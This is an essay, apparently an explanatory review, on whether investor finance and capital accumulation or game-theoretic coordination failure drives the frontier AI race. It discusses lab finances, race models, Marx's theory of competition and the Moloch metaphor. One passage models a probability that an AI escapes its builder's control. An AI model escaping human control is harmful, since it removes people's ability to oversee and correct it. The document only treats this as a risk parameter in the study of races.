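# Capital accumulation as an explanation of the frontier AI race

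## What an AI race is, who pays for it and what needs explaining

An AI race is a contest among the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, in which each one spends money, releases products or cuts safeguards faster than it would without rivals. A company that builds data centres quickly to meet customer demand is racing only to the extent that competitors make it build faster than demand alone would. Nobody can observe the same company without its rivals, so any claim that it is racing rests partly on inference from what its managers say and when they act.

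Writers who agree that an AI race is under way disagree about what drives it. Much writing on AI safety treats the race as a coordination failure that game theory can model. Left and critical scholars attribute it to capital, and specifically to how investors and cloud companies finance AI and the returns they want.

### The companies and their backers

Frontier labs train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) also compete. Their models need very large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers, own the largest data centres and rent out computing power. Nvidia and AMD design chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Google and Amazon also design some of their own.

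Very little of this would exist without outside money. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young private companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Sovereign investors, such as Singapore's GIC, make similar investments with a state's money. Lenders matter more each year. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

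Public shareholders enter when a company first sells its shares on a stock exchange, in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1* (2026), in October 2026 and began trading on November 19. It was the first major AI lab to go public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised about $81 billion. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares for individual investors. Early venture investors made billions, while the asset manager BlackRock got about half of the roughly $10 billion of shares it had asked for, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

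One company can play several of these parts at once, so some competitors earn money when a rival speeds up. Google trains its own Gemini models in competition with Anthropic's Claude, but it also supplies Anthropic with chips, and Mint's *Anthropic IPO* puts Google's stake in the company after the listing at about 13%. If Anthropic goes bankrupt, Google will cover the remaining rent, or a termination fee, on a $19 billion data-centre lease. SpaceX, whose xAI division trains the rival Grok models, has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* reported that seven technology companies, several of them Anthropic's suppliers, agreed to buy $26 billion of its non-voting shares alongside the public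 sale.

### The economic terms

Larch, an invented company, has twelve employees and trains a small model that checks hospital bills. Its founders raise $8 million by selling shares and $2 million through notes, which are loans that the lender may later swap for shares at today's price. This $10 million is capital, meaning money, and the equipment it buys, that its owners use to make more money. Larch spends $6 million of it on servers. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on things that last for years. Larch's accountants spread the cost over the six years they expect the servers to last, recording $1 million a year instead of $6 million at once.

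Larch's revenue in its first year is the $5 million it earns from hospitals. Wages and electricity cost $5 million, and the year's share of the servers' cost adds $1 million. Larch therefore has an operating loss of $1 million, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. Meanwhile, investors have grown excited about Larch, and its shares are worth two and a half times what they were. The notes are now worth $5 million to their holders, and Larch has to record the $3 million increase as a loss. Its net loss, which includes financing items and taxes as well as operations, is $4 million, although Larch paid out no cash for the extra $3 million.

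The gap can be large at real companies. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to notes of this kind, which rose in value with the company, and puts cash flow over the same six months at a positive $3.9 billion. Treating the net loss as money spent on racing would therefore be wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

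Larch's managers prefer to quote their run rate. Revenue in December was $0.8 million, which over twelve months would come to $9.6 million, almost double what they booked for the year. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also cited an annual revenue run rate, of half a trillion dollars, which is four times a quarter's revenue of roughly $125 billion. A run rate is a fair guide to a steady business, but for a fast-growing one it amounts to a forecast that revenue will stay at least as high as in the latest months.

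By its third year Larch has revenue of $9 million and costs of $7 million, leaving $2 million in profit. The owners could take that money home, but suppose they buy more servers with it and persuade investors to add $20 million in expectation of future profits. They are now accumulating capital, which means reinvesting profit, or money raised against expected profit, to command still more capital. Money raised against expected profit matters most for the younger labs. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed, far more than its customers had ever paid it.

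Suppose Larch gains exclusive control of an archive of billing codes that every competitor needs, and charges them $1 million a year for access that costs it almost nothing to provide. Economists use "rent", in a different sense from office rent, to mean income like this, which comes from controlling something others need and exceeds what competition would allow.

### The scale of the spending

Capital expenditure gives the quickest sense of the sums involved. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance for 2026 and gets $720–740 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a larger figure of $828 billion, which includes SpaceX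 and uses the top of each company's range.

The companies paying for the AI race now spend more on capital expenditure than their operations generate in cash. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had capital expenditure of $556.9 billion and operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. Reuters found that this had not happened since 2011, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

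These totals don't measure racing, though people often use them that way. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, Fitzgerald assigns only $51.1 billion to its cloud division. Much of the rest may be a response to paying customers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and a company in that position would build with or without a rival. Shareholders also don't all want the companies to spend more. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that only 16% of fund managers in a November 2026 Bank of America survey wanted companies to increase capital spending. An account in which investors drive the race therefore has to specify which investors do so and when.

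### The behaviour to be explained

Critics of the labs, and sometimes the labs themselves, describe seven kinds of conduct as racing:

- Labs hurry releases and loosen safety commitments. When Anthropic went public, some safety advocates accused it of having turned its back on its own.
- They train ever-larger models, on the view that more computing power and more data will keep producing more capable systems.
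- They build products that hold users' attention. A habit formed at home can also lead to a sale at work: Anthropic described individual users to investors as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for business contracts, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).
- They try to automate cognitive work, including their own. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.
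- They bid for control of infrastructure, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A consultant whom Mint quotes thinks that a lab that does not rush for it "will be out of business".
- They appeal to national rivalry, above all with China, when they want support from the state.
- They race at a loss. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of about $17 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO*.

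These may not all have the same cause. Media companies have long tried to hold people's attention, and lobbyists have long invoked foreign rivals to sway governments. An explanation may account well for some items and poorly for others.

### Two families of explanation

Coordination accounts start from the number of rivals and what each gains by being first. Suppose every lab would prefer that all of them slow down. A lab that slows down alone loses its position, and the danger remains because the others carry on, so none of them slows down. Researchers formalize this in race models, in which rivals trade safety for speed. The models need not specify who owns the rivals or why they want the prize. Anthropic's conduct fits the pattern well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce" the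 risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Six weeks later, on Mowshowitz's reading, the company told prospective shareholders that it would not slow down on its own. In coordination accounts, the remedy is an agreement that binds every lab.

Capital accounts start from how companies are owned, financed and made to earn a return, and many draw on Marx's theory of competition. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (Deranty and Corbin, 2022), a review of social science research, names a "capitalist imperative" and nationalism as the two pressures that shape AI. The first includes ordinary business motives, such as cutting labour costs, supervising workers more closely and seeking monopoly positions. *Missing from the Future* (jodi7768), a left-wing reading of journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, gives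 a more historical version. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its leaders decided to pursue scale, which required chips and therefore money. In 2019 they created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and from then on they needed something that an investor would value. On this view, the remedy is to change who owns and funds the labs. But the same history also gives some support to the other side, since before Microsoft had invested anything, OpenAI's founders were already worrying about who would build advanced AI first.

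The two camps have argued about this mostly through the word "Moloch", a metaphor common in AI safety circles for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they all value. In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan wrote in 2023 about an interview with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work). Tegmark had answered "Moloch" when asked why companies race towards something they fear. Carrigan found it strange that such a committed rationalist would use folklore when political economy, or even textbook economics, was available. He thought Tegmark sometimes used the word as a synonym for capitalist competition and sometimes as the name of a malign force that excused the people involved. Carrigan's evidence is this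 one interview, and he ended by asking readers whether they had seen other cases.

The standard reply is that capitalism is too narrow an explanation, because socialist states would race each other too, and researchers would compete for budgets and prestige even under a single communist world government. Some people who accept that the profit motive drives the present race still object that blaming capitalism gives no guidance, since nobody is about to abolish it.

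The first reply, that other systems could produce a race, does not show what produced this one. The practical point leaves out changes short of abolishing capitalism, such as changes to the terms on which labs borrow, who sits on their boards and who may own their suppliers. But the first reply does mean that Carrigan's side has more to show. If "capitalism" is only another name for competition, his correction changes the vocabulary but not the explanation. Ownership and finance have to explain something that the number of rivals does not, such as why labs build products to hold attention, or why a lab's pace would change when its funding changes and its competitors stay the same.

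## Game-theoretic models of AI races

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of options for each, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own choice, though every player can still dislike the outcome.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that alone has the weapons can take 2 from the other. If neither builds, each gets 0. If one builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Each country is better off by 1 if it builds, whatever the other does, so both build and end at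 −1 instead of 0.

Repeating a game can make cooperation possible, because a player who cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that this works only if the players are patient, the game goes on indefinitely and everyone can see what the others do. Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet these conditions.

Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each side's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma because a side that pauses alone always ends up worse off. The LessWrong essay adds a probability p that the AI escapes its builder's control and ruins everyone. If the gain from winning is W and the loss from ruin is D, building while the other side pauses is worthwhile only when p is below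 W/(W + D). If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to pause. Mutual building remains an equilibrium because a side that pauses alone does not lower the risk from the side that builds.

The nine-to-one ratio assumes that the builder counts everyone's ruin as its own loss. A shareholder's financial loss, however, is limited to the value of the shares. If a company treats catastrophe only as the end of its profits, and those profits are worth about as much as the prize, the threshold rises to 50%. Ownership can therefore matter in a race model by changing which losses the decision-maker counts.

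### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and teams gain little by skimping on safety.

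Once a team wins, the outcome depends only on its safety level s, which is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1.

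Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases its lower safety makes disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety.

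For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives s = 1, which a direct check confirms. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%, but its AI now fails one time in ten, so its expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Neither team therefore cuts its safety, and there is no disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ kept at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

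| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity raise the danger, as one would expect. Teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities also raises it, for a less obvious reason. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still. In the two-team case with full enmity, a team of capability 1.9 chooses a safety level of 0.95. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 1.7, it knows the rival can overtake it by setting safety just over 0.2 below its own. Since losing is worth nothing to the rival, it will do so as long as that leaves it any safety at all. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own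 safety to 0.2, which creates an 80% chance of disaster. Knowledge increases the risk overall because two strong teams are close together much more often than every team is weak.

The paper notes an exception to this result. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know every team's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. The paper also warns that secrecy may hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

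The most important quantity in a dispute about capital is e. The mathematics is the same whether e stands for national hostility, a founder's conviction that rivals would misuse the technology, or the money that a lab's investors lose if another lab develops it first.

### What later models add

Teams in Armstrong's model choose only once. Han and co-authors use evolutionary game theory to model which strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing well. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each. Unsafe development is faster, but each unsafe round increases the chance that the company loses all its earnings, including any prize, while its rival keeps its own.

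*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), by Domingos and Han, calculates total payoffs for companies that never change strategy. Two safe companies expect 59 each. When an unsafe company faces a safe one, the unsafe company expects 121.6 before accounting for its own risk, and the safe one expects 5.4. Two unsafe companies expect 68 each before risk. If the maximum chance of losing everything is below about 52%, only mutual unsafe play is stable. Above about 92%, only mutual safe play is stable, and between those thresholds either can persist. The same totals imply that two unsafe companies do better than two safe ones when the maximum risk is below about 13%. In that range, the companies face no dilemma among themselves, though people outside the game may still have reason to worry.

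*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, with a catastrophe hitting everyone. As the number of firms grows, they shift more of the industry's resources to speed. Beyond a critical number, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds all of them relieves the pressure on each.

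Other models let players wait and respond. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) studies an international race in which, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), waiting allows further learning. Fudenberg and Koh's own model has two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

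The outcome depends on the rate of disaster risk. Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profit at rate 2 and lowers its rival's at rate 1, while safety advances at half of top speed. If the risk is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a pace that keeps to the safety threshold. Above 1, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, a firm will keep to the safe pace if its rival responds in kind, but will race if its rival always races. In one example with a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows for a while when its rival never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing.

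Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival reacts, so the longer it can hide, the more it gains by breaking a truce. The two results are compatible, because Armstrong's teams use what they know to make a single choice about how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to punish cheating. AI labs release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, which makes them more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

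Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of a race comes from rivalry. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three labs racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting how much computing power each lab put into research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If only one lab slowed to the pace set by that rule, its rivals would slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That fits Anthropic's statement to shareholders that it would not slow down alone. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that five AI companies and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The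 accord does not limit speed, and in the model it does not change the labs' incentive to race.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's worked example, and Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research. He then infers how much each lab must gain from speed to choose that share. On a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe is 139 points, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes at least 8.3 points of risk. The ordinary preference for earlier money accounts for 0.25 of those points, and each lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on the others accounts for 0.5. Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest for the prize.

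Finance could affect the model through the preference for earlier money, which Gan sets at 3% a year. If a lab's backers wanted 24% a year instead, the same formula would assign 2 points to impatience and 4 to disregard for others' risk, leaving only 2.3 for the contest. A model fitted this way can therefore attribute the effect of impatient capital to the contest. Gan's data cannot separate the two, because he calculates the contest's part as the remainder after the other terms.

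### A simulated race

In a simulation exercise, people play the labs and governments, so the players' aims don't have to come from a formula. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. An outside specialist conducted structured interviews with the three lead facilitators, covering 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

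Races generally developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. All players tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. Companies usually sided with their home governments. Cooperation was difficult and mostly top-down, through nationalisation or public-private partnerships, and deception was common even after players agreed to slow down. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which counts against the usual assumption of a single winner.

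The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 43 games, because it consists of what three facilitators remember, and they helped run a game whose stated purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risk. The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race, so we learn little from the fact that players raced. The gap between what companies told governments and what they did internally is more informative, because Armstrong's model has no governments for a team to reassure.

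### What the models take as given

The players differ between models. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), they are the United States and China, while in Gan's model they are three American labs. Each player acts as a single decision-maker. A modeller can represent some facts about ownership by changing the payoffs, but the result may depend on the model. In Armstrong's model, Google's stake in Anthropic would lower its enmity towards the company and make the race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the only change is that Google loses less when Anthropic advances, racing together becomes more profitable, and with a constant level of risk, the danger must be greater before the firms hold back. A dispute between a lab's managers and its shareholders is harder to include because it requires extra players and a game inside the company.

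Models of AI races usually just assign the prize a value. Armstrong and colleagues set it at 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether countries would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, includes a "winner's advantage" that works almost the same way as enmity, by lowering what a safe loser receives. These values strongly affect the results. When Gan cuts the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter and leaves the importance of speed unchanged, research falls from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Choosing a realistic value requires some account of how AI companies expect to make money.

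Developers stay in the race for different reasons in different models. Armstrong's teams cannot leave, and the teams in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model gain no protection by leaving. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause at any time, and lose only the extra profit that progress would have brought. A lab that has signed a contract for years of computing capacity may still have to pay for it during a pause, which a modeller could easily represent by subtracting a penalty from the lab's payoff when it slows down.

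The largest gap in these models is the supply of money. Fudenberg and Koh assume "no direct cost of development". In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and the payoff excludes revenue from customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary each firm's resources and find that more resources always bring AGI sooner. Evidence that a lab sped up after raising money, while its rivals stayed the same, is therefore not enough to refute a race model. But none of these models explains why investors supply the money, or why a race might lead them to supply more. To explain that, a modeller would have to include investors as players with their own options and returns, rather than only change the labs' payoffs.

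A game-theoretic model can include investors, and such a model would also explain the race by capital accumulation. But payoffs are easy to add, and someone who chooses them after seeing how the players behaved can make almost any behavior an equilibrium. A good fit is therefore evidence only when the payoffs come from an independent source, such as contracts, accounts or the terms of a share sale.

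### Which behaviours the models predict

Of the seven kinds of conduct that critics describe as racing, these models most directly predict hurried releases and looser safety commitments. In the models, labs also have a reason to acquire chips and data centres wherever those would make them faster, and to use AI to speed up their own research. The models do not explain why progress should come from ever-larger AI models. Gan, for instance, assumes that more computing power produces more capability.

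These models leave out products that hold users' attention. In Gan's model, computing power spent on customers earns a lab nothing, so an engaging chatbot would waste chips. The models omit the automation of other companies' office work for the same reason, although Dasdan applies the prisoner's dilemma to the related question of why employers turn higher productivity into more output instead of shorter hours. Models with states as players take national rivalry as given and do not include a company that talks up the rivalry to win favours from its government.

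In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative. This resembles racing at a loss, but the expected value in the model is negative because of the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's operating loss had nothing to do with catastrophe, and somebody had to finance it.

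## Marx on competition, and the Moloch metaphor

Race models assume players who already want to win. Many accounts based on capital accumulation take their theory of competition from Karl Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867), which offers a reason why business owners have to keep competing whether they want to or not.

### A producer who doubles his output

In Marx's example, every producer in a trade makes 12 articles in a 12-hour working day and sells them for 12 pence each. Materials cost 6 pence per article, or 72 pence a day, and wages cost 60 pence a day. Sales bring in 144 pence, which leaves the owner a profit of 12 pence.

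One producer finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. His wages stay the same and his materials double, so each article costs him 8.5 pence instead of 11. He has to find buyers for twice as many articles, so he lowers his price to 10 pence. That is below the going price but above his cost, and his profit rises to 36 pence a day.

His rivals now have to adopt the new method, and once they have all done so, the extra profit vanishes. Marx does not calculate what happens to a rival who refuses, but the answer follows from his figures:

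| | Price | Articles a day | Sales | Materials and wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every producer at the start | 12d | 12 | 144d | 132d | 12d |
| The first to switch | 10d | 24 | 240d | 204d | 36d |
| A rival who keeps the old method and matches the price | 10d | 12 | 120d | 132d | −12d |
| Every producer after all have switched | 9d | 24 | 216d | 204d | 12d |
| A producer who goes back to the old method | 9d | 12 | 108d | 132d | −24d |

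Marx calls this pressure a "coercive law of competition". The producers earn no more than before, but none can afford to return to the old method. Their customers now pay a quarter less. The example leaves out the cost of new equipment. If the method required a machine, every producer would have to buy one to keep earning the same profit.

### Why owners reinvest, and what happens to the losers

Twelve chapters later, Marx gives the example of a cotton spinner who has £10,000 invested and makes £2,000 a year. If he spends the profit, his mill stays the same size, but if he puts it into more cotton, machinery and workers, he makes another £400 a year, and reinvesting that £400 brings in £80 more. The spinner decides how much to spend and how much to reinvest. But the capital that a business in his trade needs keeps growing, so he has to expand his own capital to preserve it. If he reinvests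 nothing, his mill eventually becomes too small to compete.

The owner's character matters little in this account. Marx says the owner, like a miser, wants wealth for its own sake, but the miser does so from a personal quirk and the owner because he is one wheel in a mechanism. Marx quotes a 1795 description of Manchester, where early manufacturers lived so frugally that serving guests a pint of foreign wine attracted comment. By the end of the century, manufacturers there lived in luxury and sold their goods all over Europe. The trade's continued growth evidently did not depend on personal thrift, though one city's manufacturers are weak evidence for a general law.

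The compulsion applies to owners who want to stay in business. An owner can still sell the mill and retire, but the buyer then faces the same compulsion.

A producer who cannot match the price eventually runs out of money, and creditors sell his buildings and machines, often cheaply, to the firms still in business. Marxist economists call this centralisation, meaning that existing capital passes into fewer hands. *Slow Growth, Destructive Competition, and Low Road Labor Relations* (James Crotty, 2000) describes how American price wars in the late nineteenth century caused so many losses and bankruptcies that a wave of mergers followed, which produced the great trusts.

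### Coerced investment

The economist Crotty combined Marx's theory with John Maynard Keynes's. His article *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory* (1993) uses the term "coerced investment" for investment that a firm makes because not investing looks riskier than accepting a poor return. Crotty wanted to explain how American goods-producing industries had invested over the previous fifteen years. He added Keynes's view that nobody can know the future well enough to calculate it, which he argued follows from Marx's own assumptions.

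Sitting out is dangerous because of the cost structure of industries such as steel, cars and semiconductors. Crotty writes a firm's total cost as C = k + xQ, where k is the fixed cost of its plant, x is the cost of making one more unit and Q is the number of units. If k is 1,000 and x is 1, a firm that makes 500 units has an average cost of 3, while one that makes 1,000 has an average cost of 2. In a price war the price can fall almost to 1, because any sale above that helps cover the fixed cost. A firm with spare capacity can start such a war because it can serve the customers it takes. So when one firm builds much faster than demand grows, its rivals build too, in self-defence.

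Leaving the industry is expensive as well. Crotty cites a study of aerospace in which equipment sold outside the industry fetched only a third of its replacement cost. Firms may therefore stay in unprofitable competition for years, knowing that the survivors will earn high profits once enough others have left and that they might be among them. The most efficient firms won't necessarily win, since they may have borrowed heavily to buy the best technology, and financial reserves may matter more than efficiency.

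A game with two invented steelmakers, Alder and Birch, shows the structure. Each decides whether to build a new mill, and the table gives yearly profits, with Alder's first:

| | Birch does not invest | Birch invests |
|---|---|---|
| Alder does not invest | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| Alder invests | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

If Birch holds back, Alder earns 12 by investing and 10 by not investing. If Birch invests, Alder earns 5 by investing and 2 by not investing. Investing is better either way, and the same is true for Birch. In this prisoner's dilemma, both invest and earn 5 each, though they would have earned 10 each if neither had invested. Alder's managers judge the mill worthwhile because they would have earned only 2 without it. An accountant who compared only profits before and after would call it a mistake, because profit fell from 10 to 5.

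So far this is an ordinary race model, and the players could as well be two armies. With debt, a firm that falls behind can go bankrupt. If Alder owes its lenders 4 a year, it defaults on a profit of 2, whereas a firm without debt could earn 2 and carry on. If both firms owe 6 a year, both go bankrupt if both invest.

Ownership also changes the game. An investor who owned both firms would compare total profits of 20, 14 and 10, and would tell both to hold back. A large enough partial stake can have the same effect. Suppose each firm's managers count a fraction f of the other's profit as their own. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when 10 + 10f is at least 12 + 2f, which requires f to be at least a quarter. Above three sevenths, restraint is the better choice whatever the other firm does. Google's stake in Anthropic is well below a quarter, so it would not be enough with these numbers.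 Each variation keeps two firms with the same technology and changes only the finance or the ownership.

Crotty worked out the role of finance with Goldstein. In *The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility, and Competitive Regime Shifts on Investment*, a firm's investment depends on the profit it expects, how fierce the competition is and how precarious its finances are. Managers, who are not the owners and have different aims, want the firm to last and grow. In *The Investment Decision of the Post Keynesian Firm*, Crotty and Goldstein stress that payments to creditors are certain while the returns on a new plant are not. They describe the link between competition and investment as "invest-or-die".

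Debt can also hold investment back, since heavily indebted managers have reason to avoid borrowing more. Fierce competition also reduces the profits that would pay for new plant. Crotty cites figures showing that investment worldwide grew by 7.0% a year from 1966 to 1973 but by only 2.7% from 1990 to 1996, even though he thinks competition had become more destructive. He blames high interest rates and volatile exchange rates for much of the slowdown. Competition therefore does not produce an investment boom on its own, because firms also need financing on terms they will accept.

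### *Meditations on Moloch*

In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice children. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. He answers that nobody does, and he uses the name Moloch, taken from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, to convey vividly that no one is in charge.

He uses the term "multipolar trap" for a situation in which people competing for one thing get a chance to pull ahead by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the others have to copy them or drop out. Once everyone has done it, nobody is ahead and they have all lost what they gave up.

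In one of his examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. A farm that then switches off its filter earns $999, while the other 999 farms drop to $699. Others follow, and the lake fills with waste again.

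Alexander lists fourteen cases. On a crowded island, rats that make art lose out to rats that spend all their time looking for food. Parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up with the same houses and less time. Countries buy weapons that cancel each other out, and cancer cells multiply until they kill the body. In the last four cases, which include scientific publishing and the US Congress, competition is too weak to eliminate those who resist, but it still rewards wasteful behaviour.

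Capitalism is fifth on the list. A garment maker might like to pay his workers more, but cheaper rivals would then bankrupt him. Alexander says capitalism is a big part of what Moloch stands for, but only a part. He also says that, from what he knows of Marx's work, Marx understood this kind of trap very well, and that reducing it to a complaint about greed does Marx a disservice. Carrigan's criticism that "Moloch" replaces political economy with folklore therefore applies better to Tegmark's interview than to the essay that made the word popular.

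Four things hold the traps back, in Alexander's view:

- Spare resources let people do things that bring no competitive advantage. The first rats on an empty island have time for art.
- Physical limits restrict how far anyone can go. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them.
- Some competitions reward people for giving others what they want. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers.
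- Coordination, through governments, social codes or friendships, can punish those who defect.

Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. Competition would push a plantation to use a pesticide that raised its yield, even if it made customers ill without their knowing why. If the plantation could buy machines that picked coffee, it would no longer need to attract workers. Technology might improve coordination, but governments also compete with each other. His final hope is therefore a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is so far ahead that nothing can compete with it.

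The metaphor has since spread to technical work on AI. El and Zou borrowed it for their paper "Moloch's Bargain", according to *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the blog Language Log.

### Where Marx and Alexander part

Marx and Alexander both describe people who would behave differently if competition allowed it. Marx's spinner might prefer to spend his profit, and Alexander's garment maker might prefer to pay higher wages. Neither writer thinks replacing these people with kinder ones would change much. On either account, an AI executive could sincerely fear the technology and still build it.

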